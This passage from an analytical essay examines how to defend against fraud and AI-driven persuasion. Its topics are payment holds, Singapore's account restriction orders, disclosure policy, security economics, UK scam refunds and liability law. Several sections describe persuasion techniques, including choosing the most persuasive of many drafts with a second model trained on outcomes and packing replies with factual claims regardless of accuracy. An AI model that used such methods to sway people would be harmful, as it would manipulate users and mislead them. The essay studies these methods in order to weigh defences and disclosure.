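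Arup told the *Post* that it couldn't give details during the investigation, so it isn't clear which of these rules the company already had. A written rule may not help much when a senior officer seems to be ordering an exception. Hong Kong police pointed out that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses. The call-back rule therefore has to apply to the most senior people too, and they have to welcome the calls.

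Criminals keep finding companies without such checks, or with checks that fail. In Singapore, losses to business email compromise nearly tripled in a year, to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, while total scam losses fell. Stolen money can sometimes be recovered. The Singapore Police Force's *USD 12.8 Million Recovered From Business Email Compromise Scam* (2026) reports a recovery made with the bank OCBC and the Cambodian police.

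### Delays and rights to cancel

Many countries give consumers time to change their minds. The European Union allows 14 days to cancel most purchases made online or at the door, and US federal rules allow three business days for many doorstep sales. These rights burden honest buyers little, but they also seem to do little. The legal scholar Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed American sellers and found that customers seldom cancelled. Some were no doubt satisfied, but a right to cancel protects only people who have begun to doubt the purchase, so it fails the test of working while the person still believes the lie.

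A delay that the bank imposes does better on this test. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Good measurements of how much fraud such holds prevent are hard to find. Singapore's police estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by stepping in while victims were still being deceived, though nobody can know exactly how much those victims would have sent. Losses in the same period were S$411 million.

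Delays also inconvenience honest customers. If one payment in 1,000 to a new recipient is fraudulent, a bank that holds them all will delay 999 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Waiting a day for a large transfer may be tolerable, but it would be much less so for someone paying a deposit on a flat that another buyer also wants.

### Restricting the victim's account

Some people keep paying scammers even after their bank, their family and the police have all told them it is a scam. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 is the clearest attempt to deal with this. Before the Act, the police had no power to stop victims from transferring the money. Victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first nine months of 2024, and these scams accounted for 94% of the losses, according to the minister's speech introducing the law (Sun, 2025, *Second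 Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*).

Under the Act, police who have reason to believe a person will send money to a scammer can order banks to block that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. They are supposed to issue an order only after persuasion has failed.

The first order, in July 2025, concerned a 75-year-old woman who thought she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she had sent about S$600,000 over three to four years, between S$1,000 and S$5,000 at a time, to a man who also used AI to make video calls. In April 2025 her bank flagged a transfer of S$67,000 and the police contacted the family. Three months of explanations didn't convince her, and she tried to pay from relatives'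 accounts and planned to sell her S$2 million flat. The order stopped the payments, but in March 2026 her daughters said she still believed in the man. They called the order the best thing that had happened to the family. She had been diagnosed with psychosis, so she may not be typical of people who need an order.

The law is a very small part of Singapore's defences. The police issued 12 orders in the law's first seven and a half months, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), although the government had expected five to ten a month. Two of the 12 had already run for the full 180 days. Twelve orders are far too few to explain the 18% fall in scam losses in the first half of 2026.

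Even so, an order is a heavy burden. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for access to money to live on, which the police approved. The banks said that finer controls, such as letting regular bills through, would need major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize them. An order also freezes accounts shared with a spouse. Sun told parliament that the ministry would have liked to exempt joint accounts that need every holder's consent, because scammers are less likely to empty them, but the banks couldn't easily do this.

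A victim under an order can still send money through cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic wallets or remittance companies, which the order doesn't cover, or have a friend send it. Scammers in Singapore also collect cash in person. The order ends after 180 days even if the person is still determined to pay. About 90% of those who responded to the public consultation supported the law, while a minority thought it intruded on people's freedom to use their own money. The time limit is a compromise between these views. Sun said that the state "cannot handhold the victim indefinitely" and that the victim is responsible once the order ends.

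A newer Singaporean law puts more of the burden on suspected scammers. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, said police could have a suspicious account disabled for 30 days, with one extension, before any scam takes place. This protects victims without freezing their own money, but the lower standard of proof makes mistakes more likely. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in September 2026 after members raised concerns about innocent people losing access to their accounts.

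### Beliefs that pass no checkpoint

All these procedures protect an action at a particular moment, such as a login, a transfer or the marking of a ballot. If six months of conversation lead someone to distrust vaccines or despise a neighbouring country, there is no moment at which a bank clerk or a second signature could intervene. The Singaporean order protected the woman's savings but left her belief intact. Protecting the savings is most of what matters in a fraud, but an attacker who wants to change how people vote is trying to change their beliefs, and a secret ballot does not stop people from voting on a belief the attacker gave them.

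A limit on how fast and how much AI systems write may be a partial exception. It applies during the conversation, and nobody has to decide which messages are manipulative. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, such a limit removed AI's lead over coached debaters. But it reduced the AI's persuasive effect by only about 30%. The AI was still as persuasive as a very good human persuader, and it never gets tired and costs almost nothing. People also kept talking to the slowed AI for about as many turns as they did without the limit.

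The speed limit would greatly inconvenience honest users if it applied everywhere, because someone who wants help with a tax form doesn't want 50 words every minute and a half. Applying it only to political conversations would require recognising them, which brings back the problem of detection. Attackers could avoid the limit by running a downloadable model on their own computers, though a social network could still limit how quickly any account posts. The limit could also help a fraudster pretending to be a friend, because participants rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

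## Whether to publish persuasion techniques

The idea of limiting how fast AI writes comes from a published experiment. A regulator can use the result to design a rule, but a fraudster can use it to write a better prompt by asking for as many factual claims as possible. People in computer security have argued about this problem for decades, because a description of a software flaw helps both those who fix it and those who exploit it.

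### Three policies for software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell only its maker. This protects users as long as no attacker finds the same flaw, but a maker who faces no publicity has little reason to fix it quickly. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes all the details immediately. The maker then has to act, but attackers can exploit the flaw before a patch exists. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker first and publishes later, and the main dispute is over who sets the publication date.

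Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, decides for itself when to publish what it finds. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had let software makers choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Makers now have 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise it publishes without waiting for a patch, though it allows another 14 days if one is nearly ready. Willis (2025) pointed out that a patch protects nobody until users install it, and announced a trial in which the team also reveals, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so.

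By July 2025, makers had met Project Zero's deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. The deadline probably helped, but makers may have become faster for other reasons, and some of them prioritize Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline.

The team argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually cover one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone who can work out the other steps could usually have found another flaw. Once a patch is out, keeping the flaw secret helps even less, because attackers study the patch to see what it changed.

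### Attacks before and after publication

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck first recorded as attacked in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published. The figure was 29% in 2025 and 24% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). Keeping these flaws secret would not have protected users from the attackers who already knew about them.

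For the other 77%, the first recorded attack came after publication. Attackers might have found some of these flaws anyway, and security firms recognise an attack more easily once they know what to look for, so the 77% may overstate how often publication led to attacks. The median time from publication to the first recorded attack fell from 120 days to 80.

The number of early attacks is more reassuring. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. But that may be only because attackers lacked the time to use them all, which AI could change.

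### When publication helps

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from the debate over disclosing software vulnerabilities. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that those arguments depend on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere. In their framework, the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

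Attackers gain little from publication if they would have found the technique anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the technique but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they didn't already know the technique, can use the knowledge, and have a fix that reaches the people who need it.

Software flaws mostly meet the conditions under which publication helps defenders. Makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks, building by building.

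A simple calculation combines these conditions. Suppose that *a* attackers would have the technique anyway, *g* more get it only through publication, and publication leads to defences that protect a share *s* of the potential victims. If harm is proportional to the number of attackers and to the share of people still unprotected, publication changes it from *a* to (*a* + *g*) × (1 − *s*). Publication therefore reduces harm if:

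*s* > *g* / (*a* + *g*)

With made-up numbers:

| | Software flaw | New persuasion technique | Old persuasion trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who would have it anyway | 60 | 30 | 76 |
| Attackers who get it from publication | 20 | 50 | 4 |
| People whom publication protects | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm without publication | 60 | 30 | 76 |
| Harm with publication | 16 | 72 | 72 |

The 10% is close to what phishing lessons achieved in the San Diego hospital trial. Even such weak protection justifies describing the Spanish Prisoner letter, which swindlers have known for more than a century. For a new technique, 10% is far below the 62.5% that the formula requires. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the calculation counts only misuse, and it leaves out the other benefits of open research.

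### One technique, premise by premise

In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published their method of using a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations with known results, to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts.

Choosing the best of several drafts is a standard method in machine learning, so a large advertiser or a government has staff who would think of it without reading about it. A small group of fraudsters probably doesn't, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because a researcher should ask what policy the whole field ought to follow.

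AI makes the method much easier to apply, because a coding assistant can help turn a published description into a working program and a model can follow published instructions immediately. Human persuaders gain less from such descriptions. The elite debaters Hackenburg and colleagues coached did not clearly improve.

Some defenders can use the knowledge too. An AI company, for example, could check whether customers are training its models this way. But the listener can do almost nothing with it, because learning that a reply was the best of 12 drafts doesn't help anyone tell which of its claims are false.

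The clearest argument for secrecy is that human weaknesses have no fix that can be distributed like a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as proof of identity, which people would lose a lot by giving up. Being willing to change one's mind on hearing new facts is even more valuable. A general warning that messages may be untrustworthy would burden everyone and could make people doubt true ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws.

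### A replacement for cryptography, but not for people

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

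This partial disclosure is useful because a replacement already exists. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Other organisations can do the same without knowing how the attacks work. The announcement may help attackers a little, since knowing that a weakness exists gives them more reason to look for it.

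Now suppose a company announced that its model had found a powerful new way to win people's trust, but withheld the details. Ana couldn't switch to another way of trusting people, so she could only trust everyone less, including honest suppliers.

Some of the procedures around her can be replaced, though. A company whose model could imitate any voice could warn banks privately, wait until they stopped accepting voices as proof of identity, and then publish. Coordinated disclosure also makes sense when the flaw is in an AI model, because a 90-day deadline would put pressure on someone who can fix it. OpenAI's later models, for example, nearly closed the gap in refusals that Kowal and colleagues had found in GPT-4o.

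### What defenders gain

Nobody can build an inoculation game or warning without a description of the persuasion technique it covers. Inoculation had only modest effects in the trials, but regulators and platforms need descriptions too, because they can hardly write or enforce a rule against a technique that only its inventors understand.

Ginis and Klein propose a shared public registry of manipulation techniques, modelled on databases of software vulnerabilities. It would help most where an entry could include a remedy. For example, companies that read about suppliers who build up trust for months and then change their bank details could learn to confirm such changes by calling a number obtained independently. An entry on making many factual claims quickly would be much less useful.

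Publication also lets outsiders check what companies report about their own products. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The company released all the materials others need to run such studies. The release matters because the AI's success at manipulating people in one area did not predict its success in another. It was least effective on health, for example, so a reassuring result there is weak evidence about investments.

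Advertisers and governments already know many persuasion techniques from years of testing messages on large audiences, so secrecy mostly keeps the public uninformed about them. Secrecy could also concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that actors with privileged access to persuasive training methods could gain a large advantage in shaping opinion. This argument for publishing is strong for techniques already in wide use, but weaker for those that AI has only just made possible.

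### What attackers gain

Persuasion research tests many settings, so an attacker can use its results to choose which ones to combine. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. Nearly 30% of that AI's factual claims were inaccurate, which would matter to an honest campaign but not to a fraudster.

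Developers can also use a benchmark, a standard test that scores models, as a training target, adjusting a model until it scores higher. The more accurately a test measures real changes of belief, the more useful it is for both safety and manipulation. Counting a model's manipulative tactics instead would help attackers less, but it is also less informative, because the number of tactics didn't consistently predict success in the DeepMind studies.

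The 2025 experiments also suggest that a record of how persuasive each conversation was is more useful to an attacker than a collection of good examples. Training models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations raised their effect by only about 0.3 points, which could be chance. Using the second model to choose replies raised it by 2.3 points, though the comparison isn't exact because that model had learned from many more conversations.

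### The dispute over simulated people

In a 2026 post on cognitive security, Steinhardt proposes testing AI systems on simulated people, because such tests would be cheap enough to repeat on every new model. Large studies of real people would show whether the simulations were accurate. One commenter called this an especially risky kind of safety research, because a manipulator could practise on any simulation that predicts how AI affects people. The commenter thought the hardest part would be making a test good enough to detect danger but not good enough to train on, and preferred independent surveys of users.

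Steinhardt agreed that the risk was important but thought it was limited. The simulated people only have to be realistic enough in the short term to make a model behave as it would with real users. An unscrupulous company could train a model on them, but it can already train on its own users, so it would gain little. Outside evaluators would gain more, because they have few users to study and need to compare models under the same conditions.

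The point about realism is convincing. To test whether a model flatters lonely people, evaluators need a simulated user who writes like a lonely person, but that user's beliefs don't have to change as a real person's would. The comparison with large companies is less convincing, because it leaves out attackers who have no users. A good simulation would give a small political campaign or a gang of fraudsters the same benefit it gives evaluators. Evaluators could keep the simulation on their own computers and limit access, but then fewer people could check whether it was accurate.

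Steinhardt accepted that researchers probably need data from real people to study long-term effects. He pointed to a study in which researchers paid randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and measured the effects on their well-being. A similar study of chatbots wouldn't expose anyone to new manipulation or create a tool that manipulators could use.

### What researchers and companies release

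Researchers already withhold some material. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released the AI's exact instructions, the analysis code, enough data to reproduce the results and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and, when paired with the results, could help someone train a persuasive model. Withholding the transcripts fits the evidence on which data are most dangerous. The instructions are easier to misuse than the transcripts but also easier to guess, since they mostly tell the model to use information.

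Withholding transcripts mainly stops attackers with little money. If each conversation took 15 minutes and participants earned the £12 an hour paid in the 2026 study, collecting another 56,283 conversations would cost about £170,000 in wages. A government could easily afford that, and a company with a popular chatbot could collect similar data from its users for almost nothing.

AI companies' safety frameworks, their rules for testing models for dangerous abilities, differ on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. King reports that Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, now has an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose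 AI also lists harmful manipulation among the main risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. These documents cover AI models, so a researcher who discovers a new persuasion technique must still decide, alone or with an ethics board, how much of it to publish.

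## Who pays for protection, and who bears the harm

Publishing a manipulation technique doesn't protect anyone until someone pays for a defence against it. A bank could afford to check every change in a supplier's account details, but it has little reason to do so if Ana's company bears the whole loss when a payment goes to a fraudster.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who proposed the reference monitor) argued that systems tend to fail when the people who could protect them don't suffer the losses. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and fraud eventually became epidemic. American banks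 had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best. People sometimes date security economics, the study of such incentives, from Anderson's talk on this paper, though he says in *Security Economics* that the story is more complex.

### Harm that falls on other people

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. In an example Ross Anderson takes from the economist Hal Varian, computer owners might pay $100 to protect their own machines but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon.

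Beliefs have externalities too. A manipulated voter helps choose a government for everyone, and a patient talked out of a vaccine can infect other people. An investor who buys shares on a false rumour raises the price for the next buyer, as in the NEI Webworld fraud.

Suppose a claim-checking assistant costs $60 a year. It would save Ana $40, and by passing on fewer falsehoods she would save other people $50. Buying it would leave society $30 better off but Ana $20 worse off, so she doesn't buy it. This problem is smaller for fraud, where victims mostly lose their own money and so have good reason to be careful. It is probably largest in politics, where a person's vote almost never changes what happens to them.

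Attackers also ignore the costs they impose on others. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million. That is about $100 of harm per dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, because the costs are only American while the revenue is worldwide. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI persuasion.

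### Three ways that people's efforts combine

How much people underinvest depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases. Protection may depend on everyone's *total effort*, on the *weakest link* (whoever does least) or on the *best shot* (whoever does most). If person *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and values protection at *v*ᵢ, that person's expected payoff is:

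*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

Here *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and *P*(*F*) is the chance that the defence holds.

Suppose *P*(*F*) is *F* / (*F* + 1), so that one hour of checking gives a 50% chance of protection, two hours 67% and three hours 75%. An hour costs $10. Protection is worth $40 to Ana and $160 to Ben, who owns the company. Acting alone, Ana would stop after one hour, because a second would be worth less than $7 to her, and Ben would stop after three.

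| Protection depends on | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Best shot | 0 | 3 | 75% |

An attempt to sway an election is closest to the total-effort case, because the result depends on how many voters it misleads overall. The people who care most about politics do the checking, and everyone else relies on them. If ten more people with Ana's stake joined the example, Ben would still check for three hours and the others would not check at all, although seven hours would now be best for the group.

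Phishing for a single password is a weakest-link problem. Ben's extra hours would be wasted, since the attacker can go through Ana. But he could pay her $5 to do a second hour, and both would gain. This is a reason for employers to train staff during working hours. Exposing a forged recording is a best-shot problem, because one competent journalist can do it for everyone who trusts the result.

A procedure can change whose judgment a company's safety depends on. If any employee can send a payment alone, safety depends on the most gullible one. If two employees must approve each payment, one alert approver is enough to stop a fraudulent one, unless the second simply relies on the first.

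Varian also works out which legal rule gives people the right incentives. In the total-effort case, whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply should face *strict liability*, which means paying for everyone else's losses however careful they were. Strict liability generally fails in the weakest-link case, because people who expect full compensation stop taking care. A *negligence* rule works better there, since only those who fell below a set standard of care have to pay.

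When the model includes an attacker, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. Suppose a unit of effort costs Ana $10 and she has $40 at stake, a ratio of 0.25, while the attacker pays $2 per unit to gain $10, a ratio of 0.2. Ana then has to defend herself as hard as she can, and the attacker keeps going. If she also counted $40 that other people would lose, her ratio would fall to 0.125 and the attacker would give up. Ignoring other people's losses can therefore be enough to give the attacker the advantage.

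### When ignoring advice is sensible

People also neglect protection because it takes time. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calculated whether it was worth checking web addresses to avoid phishing sites. He assumed that checking took a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering. That averages 2.22 minutes per user a year, so checking would take 164 times as much time as recovering from the attacks. For 180 million Americans, with time priced at twice the minimum wage, checking would cost $15.9 billion a year and recovery $96 million.

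Herley measured users' losses in time because banks covered most of the stolen money. In general, if advice lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δ*p* and an attack does harm *H*, the advice is worth following only if the yearly burden of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*. Even advice that ended phishing completely would have been worth following only if it took each user less than about a third of a second a day. Herley wants experts to give less advice, rank it by importance and aim it at the people most at risk.

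The numbers have changed a great deal since 2009. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, slightly more than the $15.9 billion at which Herley valued a minute of users' time each day for a year. At that price, a precaution that took a minute a day would about break even if it prevented all of that crime, and would still cost much more than it saved if it prevented a tenth.

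In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Checking them at two minutes each would take over an hour, so a voter who doesn't bother is as sensible as Herley's users, who ignored security advice. But ignoring that advice saved society time, whereas much of the harm from a badly informed vote falls on other people. Telling voters to be more careful is therefore unlikely to work, even where more care would be worth the effort for society as a whole.

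### Products that buyers can't judge

People who do want to pay for protection may not be able to tell good products from bad ones. Ross Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Sellers have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

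Security awareness training has much the same problem. The share of employees who click on a fake phishing email depends so much on the email chosen that a seller of useless lessons can lower it by sending emails that are easier to spot each month. Buyers therefore can't easily tell from click rates whether lessons work, so a seller whose lessons do work can't easily charge more for them.

The problem is worse for an AI assistant advertised as honest, because its users may never discover a subtle bias. A maker that takes money from sponsors can also offer its assistant for free, while an honest competitor has to charge.

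Independent testing is the obvious remedy, but it matters who pays for it. Under its "Orange Book" standard, the US government tested the products it intended to rely on. Later schemes let the seller choose and pay the tester. Ross Anderson says this encouraged sellers to look for the tester who would ask the fewest questions, and that the approach failed in all of the half-dozen or so disputes he had worked on.

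Publishing test results may also help less than hoped. Since 2023, Britain's payments regulator has published how well banks deal with payment fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost more customers.

### Britain makes the banks pay

The regulator's other policy, which was much more forceful, covers *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which customers are tricked into sending the money themselves. In 2023, banks that had joined a voluntary code refunded 68% of these losses, while other banks refunded 17%. Since October 2024, every bank has had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five working days. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing, even when they had opened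 the fraudster's account.

In the first year, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five banks that received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that received the least cut it by at most 23%. We would expect this if the rule gave the worst banks the most to gain from improving, but unusually bad figures also tend to improve by themselves. The rule covered every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. However, the banks said in interviews that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls.

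| Effect in Frontier Economics' estimate | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Banks' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scams sent abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit including these two** | **−4 to +8** |

The rule's net benefit therefore depends mainly on how many fraudsters it drove to payments it doesn't cover, such as international payments and most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

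Banks refunded 65% of all the money lost in these scams, up from 54%. Higher published rates count only cases that the reimbursement rule covers. For those cases, The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* puts the refund rate at 88% of the money lost, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts it at 97% of claims.

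The main objection was that customers would become careless if they knew they would get their money back, which economists call *moral hazard*. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had been too careless, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud. But banks said carelessness was hard to prove, and a few suspected that more claims were invented than they could show. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, so customers could still become more careless as more of them learn about it.

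It is also unclear whether the fall in fraud has lasted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) cites figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, showing that APP losses rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports refunds of £72.6 million in the first quarter, the highest yet. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so some of the £316 million may have been lost before the rule took effect. The total also includes scams that the rule doesn't cover.

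The rule may also charge the wrong companies. About two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), but the platforms pay none of the refunds. The banks want obligations imposed on technology and telecoms companies. These obligations would save the banks money, but Varian's analysis supports them if a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank can stop the resulting payments. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a law that requires platforms to reimburse banks for refunds if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

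### Who should pay for AI persuasion

The closest equivalent for AI would be to make developers liable for harm their models cause. US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed this in 2025 in the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue over an AI system as they would over a defective product. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for some harms from advanced AI. Developers can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, since they can change a model once for all its users. But a fraudster who runs a downloaded model may be impossible to find, and the model's developer can't change that copy.

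Existing liability law covers little of the harm from persuasion. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to make a bad investment or believe something false about a politician would have to rely on other laws.

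The EU has gone further. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and thereby cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines from the same month distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The Act doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm, so a developer can break it even if its model learned to manipulate by accident.

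Sunstein's proposed right not to be manipulated would go in the same direction. But it is hard to prove what one person would otherwise have decided. Suppose 20 people in 100 would have changed their minds anyway, and 30 do so after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot changed ten minds, but the chance that it changed any particular one of the 30 is only one in three. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the change would reject all 30 claims. A regulator could look at the average effect instead, or a court could award each person a third of the damages.

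Independent evaluation, which Steinhardt favours, doesn't require proof about any individual. It would also help buyers tell honest assistants from dishonest ones, provided the developer doesn't choose the tester. A good test is a best-shot defence, because one laboratory can do the work for everyone. For the same reason, no single customer has much incentive to pay for it, which is the usual argument for public funding. Britain already pays for such work through its AI Security Institute. But governments also want to persuade people, so a government that funds the tests may prefer not to test its own campaigns.

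### Free speech and the price of a belief

Free speech law exists to protect persuasion. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere, but the US Constitution can protect even a deliberate lie. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Whether chatbot output counts as speech is still disputed. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined to treat it as speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argued that this was a mistake. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users have an interest in hearing arguments, including bad ones.

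European law allows more restrictions, but any government that can punish manipulation has to decide which arguments are manipulative, and it will sometimes be judging its own critics. This concern is much weaker for rules that apply whatever the message says, such as a requirement to disclose who is paying for a chatbot and what it has been told to argue.

The other difficulty is deciding how much to charge. Britain's rule can work because a bank statement shows what the victim lost. Varian's ideal fine equals the harm to everyone else, and nobody knows how to measure that harm when a chatbot makes a million people slightly more hostile to a neighbouring country. Many of them would say the chatbot had informed them. If the fine is too low, developers will treat it as a cost of business. If it is too high, they will probably make their models refuse to discuss politics or medicine. That would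 stop models from persuading people of conspiracy theories, but it would also end the conversations that talk people out of them.
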